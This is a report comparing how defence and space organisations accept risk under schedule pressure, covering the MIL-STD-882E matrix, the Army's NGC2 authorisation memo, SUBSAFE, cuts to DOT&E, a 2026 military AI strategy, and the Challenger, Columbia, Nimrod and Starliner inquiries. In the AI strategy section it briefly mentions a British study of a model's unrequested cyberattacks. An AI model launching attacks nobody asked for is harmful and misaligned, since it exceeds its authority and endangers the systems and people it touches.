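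If a new armoured vehicle's battery can catch fire with the crew inside, safety engineers first grade the severity of the worst credible result. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* classes a hazard that could kill someone as catastrophic, and one that could cause permanent partial disability as critical. The engineers then estimate how likely the fire is over one vehicle's life and look up the combination of severity and likelihood in a matrix. The version below comes from a briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, with added example probabilities from the standard's appendix.

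| Chance over one vehicle's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

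A 1 in 200 chance of a fatal fire is a high risk, because the hazard is catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability. Only the service's acquisition executive, who runs all its buying, may accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, may accept a serious risk, and a programme manager may accept a medium or low one. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) applies these levels to testing, fielding and programmes shared between services. All three officials are responsible for delivering equipment. The department has begun to replace programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", under a November 2025 strategy that makes speed of delivery the organising principle of its buying.

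The main check is the user representative, who speaks for the people who will operate the vehicle. The standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires this person to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Since March 2007, the department has also required risks to be accepted before people are exposed to the hazard, so a programme can no longer put a crew in the vehicle and seek approval afterwards.

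Suppose the engineers add a cut-off switch that lowers the chance of fire to 1 in 2,000. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, the expected number of fires falls from five per fleet lifetime to one every two fleet lifetimes. The risk is now serious, and the decision moves down one level, as it should. Then somebody argues that the crew would probably escape with burns, so the hazard is critical, not catastrophic. The matrix rating drops to medium although the vehicle hasn't changed again, and the programme manager can now accept the risk without the user representative's concurrence.

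The probability is as open to argument as the severity. To be 95 per cent sure that the chance of fire is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 vehicle lifetimes without a fire. No new programme has such data, so the estimate rests largely on judgement, often by engineers the programme pays. The "remote" band is also so wide that a chance of 1 in 1,100 gets the same grade as one of 1 in 900,000.

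Local rules can put the decision even closer to the work. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force centre that tests aircraft and engines, lets its commander accept high risks without consulting anyone outside the centre. Under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), the safety offices above the centre receive notice within five working days after the acceptance, which lets them learn from the decision but is too late for them to improve it.

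### Permission to run software

Military software needs a separate permission, called an authorisation to operate. An assessor from outside the programme checks the system's security controls, such as login restrictions and activity logs, and reports any weaknesses. The programme's staff then plan the repairs. An authorising official reads the assessor's report and the repair plan, then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The official can authorise the system (usually for up to three years), authorise it with conditions and repair dates, allow testing only, or refuse authorisation. If a high or very high risk remains, a conditional authorisation also needs the consent of the service's chief information officer.

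Conditional approval is attractive when a deadline is close, because the programme keeps its date and the approving official gets a list of promised repairs. But once soldiers depend on the system, the official cannot easily respond to a missed repair date by switching it off.

In September 2025, the department announced that it would replace this process, the Risk Management Framework, with one that uses more automation and continuous monitoring. In March 2026, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) still cited the old framework in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Army has also narrowed what needs authorising. Its interim guidance of February 2026 exempts small drones that never connect to Army networks, provided they meet other requirements, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS*. The exemption is sensible for protecting the network,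 but it leaves the security of the drone itself to those other requirements.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is an Army system that combines battlefield data so that a commander can find a target and order fire on it from one screen. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Eight weeks later, it had a version working in a field test.

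On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, any authorised user could reach all the applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did. An enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. The platform also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses awaiting review.

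Chiulli directly blamed the pace. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's description of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Written evidence of schedule pressure from the person responsible for approving a system is rare. Chiulli worked for the Army's chief information officer, not the office buying NGC2, which may have made it easier to be blunt. The memo became public only because someone leaked it.

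The companies and the Army disputed how much the memo mattered. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of problems already fixed through normal development, and Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of the process for sorting and reducing such weaknesses. By early October, according to Collins (2025), the Army said it had identified and resolved the risks. An authorisation process ought to work this way, with quick repairs following a candid internal memo, but the assurance that the problems were fixed came from the Army and its contractors, who all wanted NGC2 to succeed.

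Congress wanted more proof, and The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the draft defence bill would withhold half of the system's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report. The trials continued in the meantime, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), from Congress's audit office, lists monthly events with one division from August 2025 to March 2026. The Army's test command wrote detailed evaluations of several of them. In its report on an event in January and February, the command found progress in every part of the system but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities, among other subjects, for later tests.

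On 29 July 2026, after ten months of prototyping, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force. The general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that monitoring software had recently isolated one that behaved oddly. During the July trial, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. By September, III Armored Corps was receiving the system and giving up an older network, according to Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026).

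None of these accounts gives Chiulli's formal decision, so the case does not prove that the Army approved a dangerous system to meet a date. It does show that unassessed software was already running on the platform, so some of it got in without approval. The public evidence on whether the later repairs were sufficient comes mostly from people responsible for fielding NGC2.

### SUBSAFE separates the schedule from the engineering

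The Navy adopted a different arrangement for submarines after USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last period in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method. The shipyard had limited the inspection to avoid delaying the vessel. Fourteen per cent of the joints checked were substandard, and at that rate more than 400 in the whole submarine would have been defective.

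The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, later that year. Today, the programme manager controls the money and the schedule but can choose only designs and repairs that a technical authority has judged acceptable. The technical authority is an engineering body with its own funding and management, and its consent is required on safety matters. A compliance verifier audits the evidence that the shipyard did the work as specified. Test results or measurements must support each claim, and a missing record counts against the submarine even if the part is probably sound. NASA drew on this model for its own technical authority after losing the shuttle Columbia.

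For the battery fire, SUBSAFE's division of powers would give a different result from the matrix. The programme manager could still reject a better cut-off switch as too expensive, but only if the technical authority had already ruled the cheaper one acceptable. Anyone arguing that the crew would escape with burns would have to persuade engineers who had no delivery date to meet. The separation is incomplete, because the technical authority and the verifier both belong to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which also builds and repairs the submarines.

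Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. He also testified that it had never lost one with a SUBSAFE certificate, which was still true in 2026. The only American submarine lost since the programme began is USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. Scorpion had no certificate because the Navy had put off part of the SUBSAFE work to shorten the submarine's time in the shipyard. But according to Sullivan, the evidence suggests a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, and experts still disagree about what happened.

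Between 1946 and Thresher's sinking, the Navy lost only two other submarines, one after a battery explosion and one after a collision. SUBSAFE deals with the strength and watertightness of the hull and with recovery from flooding, so it would have been relevant mainly to Thresher. One such loss in 17 years suggests three or four in the 63 years since, though a rate estimated from a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in those 63 years, but that rate includes many losses from before 1946, in war years or in primitive vessels.

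The Navy's record also cannot show what effect independence had, because after 1963 the Navy changed its designs, welding methods, inspections and emergency systems at the same time. It did not set up the independent office that verifies compliance until 1985, and it had lost no certified submarine in the preceding 22 years. Strict engineering rules may explain much of the success, and the separation of powers may have helped those rules survive later pressure.

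Some evidence suggests that these rules hold up under schedule pressure. USS Boise lost its certification to dive in 2017, when the Navy had no shipyard free for its overhaul, and the submarine then spent years in port while commanders complained of having too few. An approver responsible for keeping submarines at sea would have had a strong reason to grant an extension. The system is weaker against false evidence. A metallurgist at Bradken, a foundry that supplied steel castings for submarine hulls, falsified strength tests for decades until 2017, so even verifiers with no deployment target were relying on invented results.

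### The independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. A letter to the defence secretary from two Democratic critics of his recent cuts traces the office to scandals over poor testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The services that wanted these weapons had also tested them. DOT&E reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress. It approves the plans for realistic trials of major weapons, and by law a major programme cannot enter full production until the director has reported on whether the trials were adequate and the weapon works. But the director cannot stop production, and the decision remains with officials who want the weapon.

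In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Published figures for the cut differ because some count posts and others count people. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The office had 94 military and civilian staff, and the order allowed it to keep 46.

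GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The officers who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they had trouble getting test data, because the order had stopped work on the contract of the institute that managed the data. They warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

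The office's list of programmes also shrank, by 90 to 94 depending on who counted. Some had ended or merged, and others were judged to no longer need oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Two Democratic lawmakers complained that missile defence programmes were among those dropped, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025).

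Faster buying routes reduce the office's reach further. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip many of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid realistic testing, which would be a form of reclassification.

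The case is useful because DOT&E's reporting line did not change. The office has lost staff, expertise and access to data, so it has moved towards the independent but poorly informed assessor in the earlier table. The effect on weapons is unknown. GAO's findings concern the office's capacity, and its summary includes no example of a faulty weapon that the smaller office missed. Such a fault might stay hidden until a war, and an office with fewer testers is less likely to find it before then.

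Hegseth also made Carroll Quade, previously the Navy's deputy for testing, acting head of the office, although the law provides for a Senate-confirmed director. In the office's March 2026 report, Quade wrote that the office had remained objective and independent, and pledged to support faster delivery of weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, also in that report, announced a study of how recent cuts to the testing workforce had affected its expertise.

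Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. For fiscal year 2027, the administration instead proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. The office also removed its annual reports from public view in summer 2026. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible, but the reports let outsiders see when the department had bought a weapon against its own tester's findings, and without them the department faces less public scrutiny when it does so.

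### Autonomous weapons and the power to waive

For weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, the department adds two reviews by senior officials above the programme. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires their approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon falls into an exempt class, such as supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official, the only one from the developers' side, is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

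The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This is defensible because, as in the radio example but at a higher level, one identifiable person must decide that waiting is worse. But the directive does not define urgency precisely, and the deputy secretary is also responsible for getting new weapons to the forces. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive.

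The directive also relies on the test office to judge whether autonomous weapons under its oversight have been tested rigorously and realistically. If the office has too few people to examine a weapon, the senior reviewers will know less about it, even if they are as independent as before.

### The 2026 strategy for military AI

In an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) orders its chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the newest commercial models are in use within 30 days of public release. The ability to keep that pace is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Seven leading projects, ranging from battle planning by AI agents to chatbots for three million personnel, must each show progress every month and give users a first demonstration within six months.

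The strategy lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described the board as a "SWAT team" and said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. The strategy also calls for rapid reciprocity, where one part of the department accepts another's authorisation. This avoids repeating checks but also spreads any mistake in the original authorisation.

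The board belongs to the under secretary for research, who also receives the monthly progress reports on the seven projects. The same official therefore monitors the schedule and can remove the rules that slow it. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board's power as worded could extend to parts of it. The strategy does not mention the directive, but it orders the AI office to align all existing AI policy with the new goals.

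The projects' leaders will answer for deployment speed, and the department will mainly fund systems that score well on usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could in principle reflect failures, but only after soldiers start using the system. The strategy sets no comparable measure for the quality of testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts that people in this position will put their effort into speed.

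The department responds that slowness is itself a military risk. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made the same argument when he announced that NGC2 was ready. An enemy who finds targets faster will kill soldiers who are waiting for a better-tested system. An old AI model can also be less safe than its replacement. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra refused far more hostile hacking requests than its predecessor.

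Astra also shows how a 30-day limit can leave officials little or no time to consider research published after a model's release. The model went on sale on 3 September 2026, so the department's deadline would have been 3 October. The British study of its unrequested cyberattacks appeared on 28 September, which would have left officials five days to take the findings into account before installing it. If the study had appeared a week later, the deadline would already have passed.

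The harm from delay also depends on whether there is a war. Suppose that fielding a command system three months early would save 1,000 lives in a major war, and that the chance of one starting in those months is 1 per cent. Waiting then leads to 10 more deaths in expectation. But suppose too that three more months of work would remove flaws that give an enemy an even chance of being inside the network when the war starts, and that such an intrusion would lead to 3,000 deaths. Fielding early then leads to 15 more deaths in expectation. Doubling the chance of war doubles both figures, so waiting is still better. Urgency alone cannot settle whether to field early, because the flaws that Chiulli described would do most of their damage in the same war that makes speed valuable.

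The argument for letting the mission's owner accept risk assumes that the owner knows the particular system and weighs delay against danger. Under the strategy, delay counts as the greater danger for every system, even before anyone has assessed that system. An official who concluded that one model needed another month would have to justify departing from the department's stated policy to a board whose purpose is to remove such obstacles.

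## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, Nimrod and Starliner

Official inquiries into the loss of two Space Shuttles and a British reconnaissance aircraft reconstructed the approvals behind each loss, in one case almost hour by hour. In 2026 NASA also published an investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose crew survived.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A pair of rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol made the boosters under a contract managed by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs what the two organisations told each other the evening before the launch.

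The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers had seen their worst case of soot blowing past the first ring. They argued that colder rubber would be harder and would fill the gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him.

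Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, deputy head of science and engineering, said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the Shuttle might not fly until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call to recommend launch.

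Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company held something close to a veto. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave it up "to accommodate a major customer". This motive is the Commission's inference, since Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to his thinking. Still, a supplier that depends on a customer's goodwill will find it hard to use a veto against that customer.

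The account of the dispute became milder as it moved up the management chain. At 5 a.m. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the NASA official above him in the launch chain, heard nothing about the dispute. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich that night about bad weather at sea but did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the issue resolved at his level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

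These officials also did not know that Marshall had placed a launch constraint on the boosters in mid-1985, after an earlier O-ring failure. A launch constraint is a safety problem serious enough to justify holding a flight. Mulloy had waived it six times in a row while managing a project that had to keep up with an accelerating schedule. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had planned for 24 flights a year by 1990, flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

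NASA had safety staff who might have objected, but nobody invited them to the call. The agency's chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20, who together spent the equivalent of 35 per cent of one person's time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality. According to the Rogers Commission, Marshall's head of reliability reported to the science and engineering directorate, where Hardy was deputy.

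### Having to prove a launch unsafe

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening he tried instead to prove that they were not, and he couldn't "prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

The switch from requiring proof of safety to requiring proof of danger matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that 10 of 100 planned launches are unsafe. Tests prove that 70 of the safe ones are safe and that two of the unsafe ones are unsafe, but are inconclusive for the other 20 safe launches and eight unsafe ones. If engineers must prove safety, the 70 launches proven safe go ahead and 20 other safe ones are delayed needlessly. With the same tests and equally candid engineers, 98 launches go ahead if engineers must prove danger, including eight unsafe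 ones.

The burden of proof shifted again the next morning over ice on the launch pad, although the ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also thought NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

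Thiokol's engineers could have made a stronger case against launching with data they already had. They compared only flights with O-ring damage, and because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature looked unimportant. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. This was partly a failure of assessment, and an approver with no interest in the schedule might not have corrected it. A working safety office might have, since looking for such patterns was its job.

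### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch decision to "normalization of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. The term describes how a group gradually comes to accept departures from what it once expected, because each one so far has ended without disaster. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule.

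The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one to a depth of 0.053 inches. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with 0.125 inches missing, so engineers could describe the damage as within a safety margin, and later damage looked familiar. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded to each confirmation of damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. In 1985, gas eroded a ring in another joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, where the predicted maximum was 0.070, and the flights continued. Moore and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an imagined auditor who approves slightly worse accounts every year.

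Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed procedure. They documented the damage, gave technical reasons for accepting it and obtained the required signatures. She also saw the teleconference as less unusual than it looks. NASA's engineers always demanded numbers, Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, and Thiokol had itself declared earlier damage acceptable. The schedule mattered because, over years, it had shaped what everyone regarded as a good enough reason to fly.

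The Commission's and Vaughan's accounts conflict over the launch constraint. NASA's rules required project offices to report constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall didn't report this one. Vaughan's claim still holds if nobody knowingly broke the rule. That is plausible, because the Commission found that the reporting rules were scattered across many documents and that people interpreted them differently.

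The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If the main problem was that Aldrich and Moore never heard the objection, NASA needed to make sure objections reached the top. If senior officials had come to accept the same damage as everyone else, hearing the objection might not have changed their minds. Thomas and Lucas testified that it would have, but officials have every reason to believe this after a disaster. Vaughan's account explains the years of acceptance better than the Commission's, but it explains the half-hour off the teleconference less well, because Lund reversed his recommendation that night without any new test of how the joint behaved in the cold.

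### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the Shuttle Columbia during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the Shuttle broke up, killing seven people. Foam was not supposed to come off, but it had done so on many flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster on another Shuttle. Managers decided not to classify that strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem before the next launch.

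The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described intense schedule pressure from an "artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. NASA gave managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

Launch film showed the foam hitting Columbia's wing but did not show the damage, so engineers tried three times during the flight to get pictures from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, ended the effort after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed as evidence. Rodney Rocha, one of the lead engineers, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it.

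Ham was also due to help manage the launch of the next flight. If foam turned out to be dangerous, that flight would be delayed, and Node 2 might be too. This gave her a stake in the answer, though it doesn't prove she was influenced by it. Like others at NASA, she also believed that nobody could repair serious damage in orbit. The board later concluded that a rescue by another Shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

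The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compared the Columbia accident with Challenger and traced both partly to constraints that the White House and Congress had imposed. It warned that NASA could not solve its problems simply by replacing people.

### NASA's technical authority

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. The recommendation, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, would let only this authority waive technical standards, a power Mulloy had used on the launch constraint. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which managers had decided for themselves after the 2002 foam strike. It would independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.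 This followed the Navy's SUBSAFE model.

In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority. He gave warrants to individual engineers, each of whom could approve or refuse technical changes to a particular system without answering to the programme. Within about two years a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced the warrants with the current arrangement, in which the chief engineer's authority passes to the directors of NASA's field centres and from them to an engineer assigned to each programme. Safety and medical officials have parallel lines of authority.

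Under the revised system, the programme manager may accept residual risk to people only if the technical authorities agree and the people in danger, or their representatives, consent. A disagreement can go up both chains of command as far as the administrator. The engineers are probably better informed than a separate headquarters body would be, because they are closer to the work, but they are less independent, because a centre director needs programmes to keep the centre's staff employed.

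Griffin faced such a disagreement in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the Shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might still break away from part of its tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that a delay would crowd later flights together before the Shuttle's retirement in 2010 and create worse schedule pressure. Neither official fought the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the heat shield. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

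Unlike Aldrich and Moore in 1986, Griffin knew who objected and why. The reform had brought the objection to the top, but Griffin still had a schedule to keep.

### Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe inside an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft was lost, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the government's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

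From 2002, British military rules required a safety case for every aircraft type, covering the hazards that could destroy the aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. A project team in the Ministry of Defence did the third and signed off the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team later graded one of them, fire from the hot pipe, "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

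Thiokol managers overrode engineers who had tried to stop a launch, whereas the Nimrod reviewers barely looked for reasons to object. Most people involved with the Nimrod assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to complete. Haddon-Cave said a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call", but it did not change their minds. Haddon-Cave (2017) later discussed Nimrod and safety cases in terms of the normalization of deviance.

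The financial pressure was less direct than a launch date. The ministry's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20 per cent over about five years, on top of the general savings listed in The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and constant reorganisation had distracted people from airworthiness. Distraction is harder to prove than an order to regrade a hazard, because people don't record what they fail to notice.

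QinetiQ did not have to keep Nimrods flying, so it nominally had the independence that Mulloy lacked. But its customer was the team whose safety case it was reviewing, and it used little of the access it had. It resembles the independent but poorly informed assessor in the earlier table, although it could have informed itself by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry's team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The failure is therefore better evidence about giving someone the title of independent adviser than about what a diligent adviser could achieve.

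### Duty holders and a separate regulator

The British government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, on 1 April 2010 (UK Military Aviation Authority, 2014). It also introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

There are normally three levels, for example a station commander, a more senior operational commander and the head of the service. Each must be able to show that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An officer who can't show this must restrict or stop flying, or take the risk to the next level. If engineers told a station commander today that a hot pipe might ignite leaking fuel, the commander would have to take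 personal responsibility for deciding whether to fly, and could not simply file a contractor's assurance.

The system leaves risk acceptance with the mission's owner, specifically the one who commands the crews rather than the one who buys or maintains the aircraft. The regulator writes the rules and audits compliance but does not accept the risk. Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator also take over the release to service, the document that sets out how a type of aircraft may fly in service. The government rejected that recommendation, so the armed services kept this sign-off.

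There is little evidence on how duty holders behave under pressure. In April 2014 the RAF grounded all its air cadets' gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy, and most stayed grounded for more than two years. The decision was expensive and unpopular, but no military operation depends on cadets' gliders, so it does not show what a commander would do with a reconnaissance aircraft that troops needed that week.

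### Starliner and the reforms after Columbia

Boeing developed Starliner to carry astronauts to the space station under a fixed-price contract. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, thrusters failed as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station. NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA commissioned an independent team to investigate and released its report on 19 February 2026. The team found that hardware failures, testing gaps, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns together "posed unacceptable risks to crew safety", according to Aerospace America. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the team described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant". NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". FOX 35 Orlando's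 *Boeing Starliner* reported that the wish to keep two companies able to carry crews had also influenced decisions.

Starliner's thrusters had failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA put a crew on the next flight. This resembles the history of the shuttle's O-rings and foam. NASA also knew less about the capsule than it needed to, because it had chosen what the report calls a "limited touch" approach to managing the contract. Its technical authorities could be formally independent of Boeing and still lack the knowledge to challenge the company.

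NASA and Boeing disagreed over whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. Boeing was confident that they could, but NASA could not rule out another thruster failure, so it sent the capsule back without them. Lund's engineers had made a similar argument before the Challenger launch in 1986 and were overruled. But NASA had a second spacecraft available, and refusing to use Starliner would have been much harder without one.

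NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until it released the report about 20 months after launch. Isaacman had a reason to be blunt, because he took office in December 2025 and was criticising his predecessors' decisions. He had also flown twice with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. But the investigators finished their report the month before he arrived, so their findings do not depend on him. Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made technical corrections and "significant cultural changes", according to KQ2.

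### Hindsight and the flights that landed safely

Investigators know which warning turned out to matter, but the people they judge saw it among many others. Mulloy testified that his office handled many problems that never reached Aldrich, and nearly all of those ended harmlessly. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, questions the Rogers Commission's conclusion that managers there knew, or should have known, that the joint was hazardous.

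Inquiries can also disagree about the same evidence. The Rogers Commission emphasised that Marshall had kept problems to itself. The House Committee on Science and Technology held ten hearings and agreed that the goal of 24 flights a year had created pressure. But it thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people who knew about the damage, and that communication mattered less. The Commission's view suggests improving reporting lines, while the Committee's suggests finding more competent approvers.

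The larger gap is in the cases that inquiries never examine. Suppose an agency makes 100 flights and loses two, one after an approver overrode an objection and one after nobody objected. If approvers overrode objections before 20 of the flights, the loss rate after an override was 5 per cent, four times the rate for the other 80. If they overrode objections before 50, the loss rate was 2 per cent with or without an override. The accident reports would be the same in either case, because they would not include the flights that landed.

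For years before the Challenger accident, NASA was under pressure to fly often, and the Shuttle returned safely 24 times. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times before Challenger's last flight. If foam had destroyed Discovery in July 2006, an inquiry would have treated the two "no-go" votes as proof that schedule pressure had overridden the technical authority. Discovery landed safely, so no inquiry examined whether Griffin had judged the risk well or had been lucky.

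## Aircraft certifiers employed by the manufacturer

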